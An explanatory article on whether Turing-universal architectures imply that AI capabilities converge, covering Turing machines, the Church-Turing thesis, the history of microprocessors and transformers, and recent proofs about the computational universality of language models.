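# Does a universal computing architecture imply convergence of AI capabilities across tasks?

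## What is a universal computer, and what is supposed to follow from it?

A universal computer is a machine that can carry out any algorithm, given a description of that algorithm and enough memory and time. The British mathematician Alan Turing worked out the idea in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer. Today's laptops and phones are universal computers, except that their memory is finite. Some people reason that if one fixed design can compute anything computable, then one fixed design of artificial intelligence (AI) should come to master most of what minds do. The commentator Liron Shapira has compared this to the way one kind of chip came to run most electronic devices. Others answer that even a home computer from 1980 is universal, and that universality doesn't determine what a system can learn, whether its skills will improve together or what goals it will have. Turing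 proved something narrower than many popular accounts suggest.

### Turing's machines

Turing wanted to settle a problem in logic, whether a general procedure can decide, for any statement in a certain formal language, if that statement has a proof. To show that no such procedure exists, he needed an exact definition of a procedure. In *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) started from a person calculating with pencil and paper and reduced this activity to simple steps. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares that can each hold one symbol, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A table of rules determines everything the machine does by specifying, for each combination of state and scanned symbol, the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

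The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine that adds two whole numbers using six rules. A row of n + 1 ones on the tape stands for n (so zero is a single 1), and a single 0 separates the two numbers.

| State | If the head scans 0 | If the head scans 1 |
|---|---|---|
| q1 | no rule | write 0, move right, go to q2 |
| q2 | write 1, move right, go to q3 | keep 1, move right, stay in q2 |
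| q3 | keep 0, move right, go to q4 | keep 1, move left, stay in q3 |
| q4 | no rule | write 0, move right, stop |

To add 1 and 1, the machine starts in state q1 with 11011 on the tape and its head on the leftmost 1. It replaces that 1 with a 0, moves right and enters q2. It passes over the next 1 and replaces the separating 0 with a 1, which joins the two blocks. The tape now reads 01111. In state q3 the head moves left until it reaches the 0 at the left end, then moves right as the machine enters q4, where it replaces one more 1 with a 0 and stops. The tape reads 00111. Three ones stand for the number 2, and the calculation takes eight steps. The same six rules add 3 and 4, or any other pair, given enough tape.

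But this machine can only add. As Rapaport (2022) points out in *Will AI Succeed?*, a machine is defined by its table of rules, so changing the table gives you a different machine. Turing showed that harder tasks do not need ever more complicated machines, and he did so by treating a table of rules as a piece of text. In his code, state 2 becomes DAA and state 3 becomes DAAA. If 0 is the first symbol and 1 is the second, 0 becomes D and 1 becomes DC. The rule "in state 2, scanning 0, write 1, move right, go to state 3" then becomes DAADDCRDAAA. Replacing each letter with a digit turns this into the number 31133253111.

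A universal Turing machine will do the addition if all six rules are coded like this and written on its tape next to the adding machine's starting position. It looks up the last recorded position of the machine it is imitating (the tape, the place of the head and the state), searches the list for the rule that fits, copies out the resulting position, and repeats. It only needs to search, compare, copy and erase. Its own table of rules stays the same for every task because the task is on the tape. According to The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *Computable Numbers and the Turing Machine, 1936*, harder work requires more storage rather than a more complex machine. Computer scientists call any system Turing-complete, or universal, if it can simulate every Turing machine in this way, given unlimited time and memory.

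### From Turing machines to every algorithm

It is a theorem that one Turing machine can imitate all the others. The further claim that a universal machine can run any algorithm rests on the Church-Turing thesis, the thesis that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective method". An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that gives the result in a finite number of steps, and that a person could in principle follow with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. The thesis is also named after Alonzo Church, an American logician who made an equivalent proposal a few months before Turing.

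Because that notion began as an informal one, the usual view is that the thesis can't be proved, though the philosopher Saul Kripke and a few others disagree. Turing thought that all arguments for it were "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". Still, the evidence for it is strong. A Turing machine can carry out every effective procedure that anyone has examined, and at least half a dozen definitions of computation, some of which look nothing like a machine with a tape, all cover the same class of functions.

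The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* collects overstatements of the thesis, among them the philosopher Daniel Dennett's statement that Turing had proved his universal machine could compute whatever any computer of any architecture can compute. Turing did not prove this. The thesis concerns what a clerk can do by following rules. Extending it to brains, or to physical objects generally, requires another premise, such as the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. Nobody had derived that principle from the laws of physics when Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* reviewed the attempts. There are also well-defined functions that no Turing machine can compute, such as the function that determines whether any given Turing machine will ever stop.

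An argument about AI therefore needs the premise that cognition is computable. Rapaport defends it on the grounds that no argument against it has won general acceptance, except possibly for conscious experience, so there is no logical reason to expect AI to fail. That conclusion seems right but modest, since it doesn't show how to make AI succeed. The premise hardly needs defending any more for tasks such as proving theorems or writing software, because computers already do them.

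### Architecture, program and skill

Much of the confusion about universality comes from using the word "system" for three different things: the architecture, the program and the skill. The architecture is the fixed design, such as the universal machine's own table of rules, the circuits of a processor, or the arrangement of layers and connections in a neural network. The program is what the architecture holds, such as the coded list of rules on Turing's tape. In a neural network, the trained weights take the place of the program. These are numbers, adjusted during training, that set the strength of each connection. The skill is what the architecture and program can do together, such as add correctly or play chess at master level.

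Universality is a property of the architecture alone. A universal machine cannot add 1 and 1 without a program on its tape, and an untrained neural network can do almost nothing, though it has the same architecture as it does after training. We also can't infer an architecture from a skill, since quite different designs can compute the same function. Skill depends on resources too. The same chess program on the same computer usually plays better with an hour per move than with a second.

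Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the full range of tasks, differ in whether they emphasize what a system can learn or what it can do. Goldfeder and colleagues arranged the definitions partly by this difference in a map that The Decoder reproduced. Two people may agree about every existing machine and still disagree about whether AGI is near, because one is thinking of the architecture and the other of the skill.

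### What universality leaves out

Turing (1950) wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that a single digital computer could do the work of all the others, with two important qualifications. The claim left "considerations of speed apart", and it required the computer to be "suitably programmed for each case".

A universal machine can, in the logician's sense, carry out computations that would take far too long in practice. For example, it can test whether a formula of simple logic is true however one assigns "true" and "false" to its variables by checking every assignment in turn. Each added variable doubles the work. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 assignments, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years. Memory is also a limit, since some computable functions would need more storage than all the atoms in the universe could provide.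 Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking none of them is universal. Turing dealt with this by imagining that one adds more storage whenever the machine needs it.

Turing had a good reason to ignore limits on tape and time in 1936. He wanted to prove that certain things are impossible, and anything impossible with endless tape and time is also impossible with less. But a machine that succeeds with endless tape and time may fail with limited amounts, so the same assumption is a poor basis for predicting what machines will achieve. The computer scientist Alan Perlis, whom Rapaport quotes, called this the "Turing tar-pit", where "everything is possible but nothing of interest is easy".

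A universal computer still needs a program, and Turing, who discovered universality, proposed to get one through learning. He wanted a computer to play the imitation game, in which it tries to pass for a human being in a typed conversation, and he guessed that a satisfactory program would take up at most about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that at that rate sixty people might finish in fifty years if none of their work had to be thrown away. He preferred to write a much smaller program, modelled on a child's mind, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educate it.

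A learner can fail to learn a function that a computer can compute. Turing had a small program running at Manchester that used 1,000 units of storage, took in a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the answer for an untried number. A learner that simply tried every possible setting of 1,000 binary digits would face 2^1000 candidates, or about 10^301. A cleverer learner might do better, and most of the tasks that people want done are probably easier to learn than this one, which Turing offered as a challenge. But how easy a task is to learn depends on the task and the learner, not on whether the computer is universal.

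### Three meanings of convergence

The claim that AI will "converge" can mean several things. Architectural convergence means that developers adopt one design for many tasks. Capability convergence means that one system becomes good at many tasks, with its abilities improving together. Goal convergence means that different capable systems come to pursue similar ends, or similar intermediate aims on the way to different ends.

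None of these implies the next. The personal computer is a very successful example of architectural convergence, and Scientific American likens it to a car that also works as a bicycle and a spaceship. Yet improving a flight simulator does not improve the spreadsheet on the same machine, because someone had to write each program separately. Similarly, when a chess program plays a copy of itself, the two sides have identical abilities but opposite goals, although both may well try to control the centre of the board as an intermediate aim.

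An argument that runs all the way from universality to common abilities or common goals has to take four steps:

1. The architecture can compute any task: some program, or some setting of its weights, performs it.
2. The architecture can learn the task: training finds such a setting with a feasible amount of data and computing time.
3. One system can learn many tasks, and its abilities rise together.
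4. Broad ability makes the tasks that systems perform, or the goals that they pursue, alike.

Turing's theorem and the Church-Turing thesis bear only on step 1, which also requires showing that the architecture is universal. The other steps need evidence about training, how skills relate to one another, and what capable systems aim at.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, combined steps 1 and 2 in one sentence in December 2025, in a public dispute with the AI researcher Yann LeCun over whether human intelligence is general at all. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis wrote that in theory, "in the Turing Machine sense", the architecture of a general system can learn "anything computable" given "enough time and memory (and data)". He added that human brains and AI foundation models, the large networks that companies train on very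 broad data, are "approximate Turing Machines".

If the sentence said "computing" instead of "learning", and the architecture were universal, it would be close to a textbook statement. A Turing machine needs only a program for that, not data. The two words in brackets are there because the sentence is about learning, and whether the claim is useful depends on how much "enough" is. If learning a task could take as many trials as there are settings of Turing's 1,000 digits, the claim might be true but would be useless. If "enough" means an amount that a company could collect and pay for, the claim is bold and interesting, and no theorem about universal machines can settle it.

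Hassabis qualified his claim with "in theory" and accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. He was also not describing the AI that existed at the time. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, though not from models built exactly like the existing ones, and said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs". These views are consistent because an architecture may be able to learn anything computable, given unlimited resources, and still learn too slowly to be of much use.

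## Why did electronics converge on general-purpose computers, and will AI do the same?

The best precedent for one architecture taking over many different tasks is the general-purpose processor. Atari's 1976 arcade game Breakout ran without a program, on a board of about a hundred small logic chips. The board moved the ball, removed the bricks and counted the points, and it could do nothing else. The following year Atari released a home console with a general-purpose processor and games on cartridges, and in 1978 it released Breakout as one of those cartridges. Because the console was so limited, the wall had six rows of bricks instead of eight, but a program now did the work that had required a dedicated board.

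Liron Shapira argued in *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* (2023) that AI will also converge on general-purpose systems. Almost any electronic device today, from a microwave oven to an electric toothbrush, contains a chip that can run any program but is programmed to do one job. Most of these devices don't need a universal computer, and Shapira points out that Breakout didn't either. This strengthens the argument, because manufacturers switched when describing a task to an existing machine became easier than building a new machine for it, and that can be true even of very simple tasks. Someone who understood this in 1976 could have predicted that boards like Breakout's would disappear, although nothing in the game itself suggested it.

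Shapira compares people who dismiss language models because they only answer questions similar to their training data to someone who sees Breakout and concludes that electronic games can do no more than bounce a ball. Games, spreadsheets and ovens all turned out to involve processing information, so one kind of machine could run them all. He expects that most uses of AI will likewise turn out to involve steering events towards a goal, and that a system able to pursue any goal it is given, which he calls "goal-complete", will replace the narrower ones.

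### From wiring to programs

Large computers went through this change long before toothbrushes did. The University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, an electronic machine with over 17,000 vacuum tubes, for the US Army between 1943 and 1945. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) describes it as universal in theory, though the army mainly used it to compute artillery tables. To give it a new problem, operators ran cables between several dozen units and set switches on each. *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) quotes a team member who compared this to designing "a special-purpose computer out of ENIAC component parts" every time.

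In the spring of 1948 Nick Metropolis and Klara von Neumann, working from plans by John von Neumann, Adele Goldstine and others, rewired ENIAC to carry out a fixed set of instructions, each with a two-digit code. A program was now a list of these codes, which operators entered on banks of switches originally meant for numerical constants. The machine first ran such a program successfully on 12 April, and soon afterwards it was simulating nuclear chain reactions with a program of about 840 instructions. By August 1952 it had worked on around 75 problems this way. Shustek (2016) notes in *Programming the ENIAC* that the original machine could do many things in parallel, whereas the converted one normally carried out one instruction at a time.

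If ENIAC was already universal in 1945, universality can't explain why it became so much more useful in 1948. Its conversion that year reduced the work of setting it up for a new task.

Cheap devices followed two decades later. In 1969 the Japanese calculator company Busicom asked Intel, then a young maker of memory chips, to produce a set of special chips for a range of calculators and office machines. According to Faggin, Hoff and colleagues (1996), who designed the chips Intel eventually made, Busicom planned seven different chips. Ted Hoff of Intel instead proposed a small general-purpose computer, programmed to behave like a calculator. It needed four kinds of chip, and one of them, the 4004, held the entire central processor in about 2,300 transistors. Busicom's managers chose Hoff's design over their own engineers' design, and Intel sent them working sets in March 1971.

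Intel had a practical reason to prefer Hoff's idea, since it employed only four or five circuit designers. *The Intel 4004 Microprocessor* (Aspray, 1997) shows that the whole industry was short of designers. Intel's president, Robert Noyce, recalled a discussion at his previous company, Fairchild, that as manufacturers moved more of their products onto chips, somebody would have to design ten circuits a day, at a time when one took a year. Each circuit would also sell in smaller numbers, so its design cost would be spread over fewer sales.

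Shapira says an informed observer could have predicted the outcome. Hoff and Noyce wrote in 1981 that the microprocessor's rapid acceptance was "in many ways predetermined". Aspray disagrees, noting that Hoff and Noyce list other possible solutions to the shortage on the same page, such as using computers to help design custom circuits. Intel's own marketing staff did not foresee the outcome. They thought of the 4004 as a small competitor to the minicomputer, estimated that market at 20,000 machines, hoped to win a tenth of it at best, and doubted that 2,000 computers were worth the trouble.

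On the other hand, several teams had much the same idea at about the same time. The Computer History Museum's *1971* mentions a processor chip that Lee Boysel created in 1969 and a six-chip computer that Steve Geller and Ray Holt designed for the F-14 fighter in 1970. Federico Faggin, who led the engineering of the 4004, told Aspray that "it didn't take geniuses" to see where the technology was heading. So Shapira is right about the processor on a chip, which informed people foresaw, though they had much more trouble predicting how many kinds of product would use it.

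### What made the general chip cheaper

Suppose a custom circuit costs $500,000 to design and $2 per unit to make, while a programmed chip costs $50,000 to program and $3 per unit. For n units, the custom circuit costs 500,000 + 2n dollars and the programmed chip costs 50,000 + 3n. The programmed chip is therefore cheaper below 450,000 units, and the custom circuit is cheaper above that.

| Units made | Custom circuit | Programmed chip |
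|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $700,000 | $350,000 |
| 450,000 | $1,400,000 | $1,400,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $2,500,000 | $3,050,000 |

The custom circuit saves a dollar per unit but costs an extra $450,000 to design, so it breaks even at 450,000 units. If the company redesigns the product once during its life, at full cost, the break-even point doubles to 900,000 units. The break-even point applies to each design separately, so a company with ten products that each sell 100,000 units would pay $7 million for custom circuits and $3.5 million for programmed chips, even though it makes a million units in total.

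Real manufacturers had further reasons to switch. The maker of a general chip sells the same part to everybody, so its volume rises and its cost per unit falls. Manufacturers can also correct a mistake or add a feature by changing the program, as Busicom did to add features to several of its calculators. But custom circuits remained a sensible choice for some products. Busicom had also hired Mostek, and in 1970, before the 4004 worked, it was selling a desktop calculator with a single custom Mostek chip.

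Many manufacturers kept using simple chips even when more powerful ones were available. Much of the demand was for microcontrollers, which combine a simple processor, memory and connections to external devices on one chip. Faggin and colleagues report that more than half of the microcontrollers made in 1995 were still 4-bit devices, about as capable as the original chip set from 1971. Some 4-bit microcontrollers were still on sale in 2026. An oven maker buys the cheapest chip that can run an oven. If AI follows this precedent, we might see many small models of similar design, rather than the few very capable models we would expect from Shapira's argument.

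### The return of special hardware

Thompson and Spanuth argue that computing has begun to move away from general-purpose processors again. They explain this shift with a break-even calculation that includes how quickly general-purpose processors improve. For decades, these processors improved so quickly that a specialized chip soon lost its advantage. At the peak, they got 48% better each year, or about 50-fold in ten years. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that at this rate, a specialized chip 100 times as fast as a general-purpose one would pay for itself only if the customer needed about 83,000 of them. If the specialized chip were twice as fast, the customer would need about a million.

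General-purpose processors then improved by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013, a rate that takes about ten years to double performance. The break-even volumes fell to 15,000 for the specialized chip that is 100 times as fast and 81,000 for the one that is twice as fast. Slow improvement also tends to perpetuate itself, because customers who move to specialized chips no longer help pay for better general-purpose ones, which then improve even more slowly and lose more customers. Those who stay include scientists with unusual calculations, who need too few chips to justify designing one, and database users, whose work does not suit specialized hardware.

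Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally developed for drawing images, gained most from the change. A typical GPU runs at about a third of the speed of a general-purpose processor but does around 100 times as many calculations in parallel. This suits neural networks, which mostly do multiplications that can run at the same time. In 2017 the GPU maker Nvidia estimated that one image-recognition network ran more than 35 times as fast on a GPU. Bitcoin miners use even more specialized chips, which can do only the one fixed calculation that mining repeats an enormous number of times.

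In economic terms, GPUs and Bitcoin chips both move away from the general-purpose processor, but only the Bitcoin chip gives up universality. A GPU can still run any program if it has enough memory and time, though it runs many of them slowly.

In 2025 and 2026, developers trained and ran large AI models mainly on GPUs and on accelerators such as Google's tensor processing units, whose circuits mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Nvidia reported revenue of about $130 billion for the financial year ending in January 2025, more than twice what Intel reported for 2024. So GPUs now benefit from the cycle of sales and investment that once favoured ordinary processors. Ordinary processors still run the operating system and supply the accelerators with data. A modern phone also contains a general processor alongside special circuits for graphics and neural networks.

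The same calculation applies to a company choosing between a general AI model and a narrow one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a narrow model costs $20,000 to build and a tenth of a cent per use, while a general model costs $2,000 to adapt and test and one cent per use. If both do the job equally well, the narrow model becomes cheaper after two million uses. An office that sorts 50,000 letters a year would take 40 years to reach that point, but a large email provider filtering spam could reach it within a day. As long as general models keep improving quickly, a narrow model may also be out of date before it has paid for itself, just as special chips once were.

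### The engineer's objection

Engineers may choose a narrower machine for reliability as well as cost. In the comments on Shapira's post, a computer engineer who had worked on everything from microcontrollers to AI accelerators argued that general-purpose chips became standard because logic gates are cheap and extremely reliable. A program can send a signal through many unnecessary steps without harm if each step almost never fails. With less reliable parts, engineers keep the number of steps down. If each of 1,000 steps works 99.9% of the time, and any failure spoils the result, the whole process works only 37% of the time.

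Because current AI is unreliable, the engineer expects that nobody will let it control anything important until tests show that it has improved, and that designers will take precautions even then. The engineer had examined a water heater in which a microcontroller switched the heating element, and its designer had added a thermal fuse in case the microcontroller left the heat on. Engineers also like the simplest part that works. This one had often used a microcontroller instead of a complete five-dollar Linux computer because it was simpler, more reliable and about three dollars cheaper. Similarly, the engineer would turn a general AI into a narrow one for each product by training a smaller network to imitate it on the task, restricting the inputs and freezing the weights.

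Shapira replied that a microcontroller and a purpose-built circuit consist of the same kind of gates, so they start out equally reliable. Software is often easier to get right than a complex circuit, and it can monitor itself and correct errors. The heater would probably have had a fuse in either case. He expects general AI to be at least as reliable as narrow AI at tasks such as driving. He conceded that the analogy would fail if general AI had an unreliable component that narrow AI lacks, but he saw no reason to expect one. He also accepted that narrower AI will sometimes save money, as special chips do for Bitcoin miners.

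Shapira seems right about the heater, but the point does not apply as easily to AI, because a network can give the wrong answer even when the chip performs every multiplication correctly. Only tests on the task itself will show how often this happens, and they could favour either a general or a narrow model. A general model may cope better with something strange on the road, but a narrow one has fewer ways to go wrong and is easier to check.

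The two forecasts are also closer than they seem in the exchange. If engineers make narrow systems by cutting down a general one, then AI has converged on a general architecture in the laboratory, even if few products contain the full model.

### Who writes the programs?

A bigger gap in the analogy is that people still had to write each program for the general-purpose chips. This was so much work that, according to Aspray, Intel for a time spent more on printing and mailing manuals than it earned from microprocessors. In the first few years, its tools for developers were more profitable than the chips. Engineers who were used to solving problems with circuits had to learn to solve them with software. As with the flight simulator and the spreadsheet, a better program for one product did not improve the others. The history of electronics is therefore good evidence that architectures converge,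 but it provides no evidence that capabilities do.

A neural network might seem to remove the difficulty, since it gets its weights from training and nobody has to write down how to recognise a face. This matters most for tasks that nobody knew how to program. In 1971, for example, no amount of money would have bought a good program for transcribing ordinary speech. It would hardly matter for a product like the one in the first example, because even if programming cost nothing, the break-even point would only move from 450,000 units to 500,000.

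However, somebody still has to collect training examples or set up exercises that a computer can score, and pay for the computing. The work moves from programming to teaching, much as Turing hoped. So training narrows the gap between AI and the chip precedent, but how much depends on how hard the task is to teach.

### One design for text, pictures and proteins

The closest parallel in AI to the microprocessor is the transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced it in 2017 for translating text. At the time, translation researchers mostly used networks that read a sentence one word at a time, while image researchers used a different design, the convolutional network, which searches for the same small patterns all over a picture. A transformer cuts its input into pieces, called tokens, and turns each into a list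 of numbers. In every layer, it updates each list with a weighted mixture of information from the others. It learns how to choose the weights during training, and none of these steps is specific to language.

In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues, also at Google, cut pictures into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. After training on about 1.3 million images, the transformer was a little worse than a convolutional network of similar size, but with up to 300 million images it was as good or better. OpenAI's 2022 speech recogniser, Whisper, is a transformer that receives sound as a chart of frequencies over time. Google DeepMind's robot-control system RT-2 divides each kind of arm movement into 256 steps and gives every step a token, so the network can produce a movement in the same way as a word.

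Predicting the shapes of proteins required more adaptation. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which did this in 2020, uses the transformer's method of weighted mixing, but its designers added operations for the geometry of molecules, which the standard design lacks. One of them uses the constraint that the distances between any three points must fit together as a triangle.

The transformer spread partly for the same reasons as the microprocessor. A research group that adopts it can use software and experience that others have already built up. The transformer also suits GPUs, because during training it can process all the tokens of a text in parallel, whereas older translation networks had to process them in order. Thompson and Spanuth note that deep-learning researchers redesigned their algorithms to take advantage of GPUs. The transformer may therefore owe some of its success to the chips that were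 available, and different hardware might favour a different design.

AlphaFold's design is close to that of a translation model, but it can't translate a sentence. DeepMind ran a stricter test in 2022 with Gato, a transformer that used a single set of weights to play Atari games, caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm. On more than 450 of 604 control tasks, it reached at least half of an expert's score. But it learned most of these tasks from recordings of specialist AI systems, which researchers had first trained separately for each task.

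The large language models that followed rely much less on such specialists. They learn many skills from one large, varied collection of text, code and pictures, and a user can often give them a new task by describing it, which no microprocessor allowed. Shapira's forecast looks good in this respect. If the economics of chips is any guide, general models will take over the many tasks too rare to justify their own systems, while companies will keep building narrower systems for work they repeat billions of times, or for work where mistakes are serious and a simpler system is easier to check.

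## Are today's neural networks universal computers?

A neural network by itself performs a fixed calculation, passing numbers through a set number of layers, whereas a Turing machine has unlimited time and tape. So the first step of the argument, that the architecture can compute any task, fails for a single pass through a transformer. That step holds once the network's output returns as input and external memory stores it, even if the network is untrained.

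### One pass and many

A language model runs its input once through all its layers to produce each token. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that compare such a pass with a circuit of logic gates. The circuits may contain AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The class TC0 consists of the problems that these circuits can solve with a fixed number of gate layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

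A transformer's pass stays within TC0 because a few layers of gates can reproduce one transformer layer, using majority gates for the averages. The number of transformer layers doesn't depend on the input, so neither does the depth of the whole circuit. This assumes that the number of digits in the network's values grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. With a constant number of digits, the pass falls into AC0, a smaller class without majority gates.

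TC0 circuits can still add, multiply and sort. The limit matters for tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then repeatedly swaps pairs of cups. Most complexity theorists believe that no TC0 circuit can find the ball after an arbitrary number of swaps, but no one has proved this. No one has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

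A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap avoids this problem, because each pass handles one swap and the next pass reads the result. AI researchers call these written intermediate steps a chain of thought. How much they help depends on how many the model may write. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that the transformer remains within TC0 if the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input's length. If the number can grow polynomially, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of steps, it can simulate any Turing machine.

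In these proofs the written tokens replace the tape. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the moves, finds the last step at which the head was on the same square, and reads what the machine wrote there. For example, in the first four steps of the machine that added 1 and 1 in eight steps, the head moves right three times and left once, which puts it on the third square. The head was last there in step 3, when the machine wrote a 1, so in step 5 the machine reads a 1.

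In 1992, long before anyone built large language models, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks are universal. These networks read one symbol at a time and carry numbers over from each step to the next. The proof relies on infinitely precise numbers, so that the digits of a single number can hold a whole tape. With finite precision, a recurrent network that has no other memory is only a finite-state machine.

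Jorge Pérez and colleagues followed in 2019 with a proof for transformers, in which the transformer imitates one step of a Turing machine with each token. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brosamle and Eckstein, 2026) calls it the fundamental work on the subject, and many later proofs reuse its techniques. But it relies on "hard" attention, which takes information only from the tokens with the highest score, whereas real transformers use softmax, a function that gives every token some weight. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof for softmax transformers, adjusted so that their attention scores grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

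### A language model as a Lag system

All these proofs concern idealised transformers. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) instead proved universality for particular networks, including one that anybody can download. They used a Lag system, a model of computation that the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system has a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step it finds the rule that matches the first few symbols, adds that rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. A language model can replace the rules by taking the first few symbols as input and generating the output that is added to the end.

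An example shows what such a simple system can do. The system always reads two letters of a four-letter string, in which one letter has a marker. It copies the first letter it reads to the end of the string and marks the copy only if the second letter has the marker.

| Step | String afterwards | Letter appended |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C* D | |
| 1 | B C* D A | A |
| 2 | C* D A B* | B* |
| 3 | D A B* C | C |

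The string has gone round almost once, and the marker has moved from C to B, the letter on its left. If the letters are a Turing machine's tape and the marker is its head, the head has moved one square to the left.

Moving the head right is much harder. Each new letter depends on the old one and on the letter to its right, so information can only travel left. To reach the square on its right, the marker must travel round the string the other way, while other markers record where it began and circulate at different speeds. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) worked out the rules for this in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. In a string of n symbols, one move to the right takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1 steps, or about a billion when n is 1,000. At ten steps a second, a language model would need more than three years to make that move.

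Each step deletes one symbol, so if every rule appended only one, the string would never grow. The system would then have no more memory than its input takes up, which is too little for a universal machine. A few of the rules must therefore append two symbols.

Lewandowski and colleagues started from a small universal Turing machine, with 15 states and two symbols, which Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published in 2009. Translated into a Lag system, it has 1,857 rules and 249 symbols. Each rule reads two symbols, and all but 14 rules append one. As on Turing's tape, the string contains both the program and the data. A model that gives the right output for all 1,857 symbol pairs can therefore run any program, so a finite test is enough to prove it universal.

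They gave this test to a Llama 4 model, whose weights its developer, Meta, had made public. A system prompt, text placed before every input, listed all 1,857 rules and represented each symbol as a pair of tokens. An automated search revised the prompt based on the rules the model got wrong, until the model got them all right. The model always chose its most probable token, so the same input would always produce the same output. A simple loop can then give the model the prompt and the next two symbols, append its answer to the string, move forward one symbol, and repeat.

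The proof seems sound, but it requires little of Llama 4. The model looks up one entry at a time in a table it has just received, and doing so doesn't draw on its knowledge of chemistry or French. The procedure also differs from how language models ordinarily run. Developers train them to predict the token directly after the text they have read, but here the output goes to the far end of a string that may be very long. Schuurmans and colleagues acknowledged that this might seem "peculiar".

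### Does the random network do any work?

More surprisingly, networks with random weights can pass the same test. Lewandowski and colleagues tried three designs: an attention network, a recurrent network, and a network that adjusts its own weights by small learning steps as it reads. They froze the random weights and trained only a code for the symbols. An encoder turned each symbol into a list of numbers, the frozen network received the lists for two symbols, and a decoder returned the symbol whose list was closest to the network's output. With lists of 64 numbers, all 30 random versions of each design passed the test on all 1,857 rules within 20,000 rounds of training, but some smaller networks never did.

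The random network must do some of the computation alongside the trained code, because the encoder handles one symbol at a time and the correct output depends on both. The two symbols are combined only inside the frozen network.

On the other hand, the random weights contain no information about the rules. Everything specific to the universal machine has to be in the code, which is large enough to hold it. The 249 symbols and a stop signal, with 64 numbers each, make 16,000 adjustable numbers, more than eight per rule. So the random network mixes two inputs in an all-purpose way, and training finds a code for which the mixtures are correct.

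In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the input and output codes of random transformers and found that how much the random network contributes depends on the task. With 1,024 numbers for each token, these networks learned to add modulo 199 (to give the remainder when the sum is divided by 199). Their answers were always correct, even for pairs of numbers not in the training data, so the codes were not just a list of answers.

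Zhong and Andreas also tested a table that assigned a random number to each of 262,144 pairs. The table has no pattern, so a network has to memorize every entry. A fully trained transformer got 81% of the entries right. A transformer with random weights, which could store the table only in its trained codes, got 5%. It stored 0.41 bits for each number that training could adjust, compared with 2.88 bits in the fully trained network. The rules of the universal Lag system probably have less pattern than addition but more than the random table, since most of them only move markers and leave the data on the tape unchanged.

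A prompt can do the same job as a trained code. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a single attention layer with random weights can approximate any function that does not change too abruptly, given a suitable "soft prompt" made of lists of numbers rather than words. The function is stored in the prompt, which encodes examples of its values at various points. The network averages these values, giving most weight to the points nearest to the one in question. This can take a very long prompt. For a function with a limited slope, halving the average squared error takes about four times as many examples if the function depends on two quantities, and about 64 times as many if it depends on ten.

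### Why a transformer can fail on long inputs

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, seem to have proved the opposite of all this. They consider a single transformer with fixed weights and fixed numerical precision that can take an input of any length and write any number of intermediate steps. They show that it is not Turing-complete, because it cannot even do arithmetic on inputs of every length.

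The sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on illustrate the difficulty, since each has a different answer. If a network stores numbers with a fixed number of digits, then as the sums get longer, the signals that mark each token's position eventually repeat, and the attention weights on single tokens become so small that they round to zero. Beyond some length, the network must get some of the sums wrong.

Unlimited precision does not remove the problem entirely. Suppose someone changes one token, other than the last, in an input of n tokens. Qiao and colleagues prove that the output of a transformer with L layers then changes by at most

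C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where ln is the natural logarithm and C depends only on the network. The reason is dilution. Attention divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens, and since the scores behind the weights stay within fixed limits, no token's share can be much larger than 1/n. After the first layer, the change therefore has an effect of about 1/n on the last position, where the answer comes out. But it has also had small effects on the positions in between. If the changed token was the first, these effects are about 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to roughly ln n. The second layer gathers them up and divides by n again, which gives (ln n)/n, and every further layer can contribute another factor of ln n.

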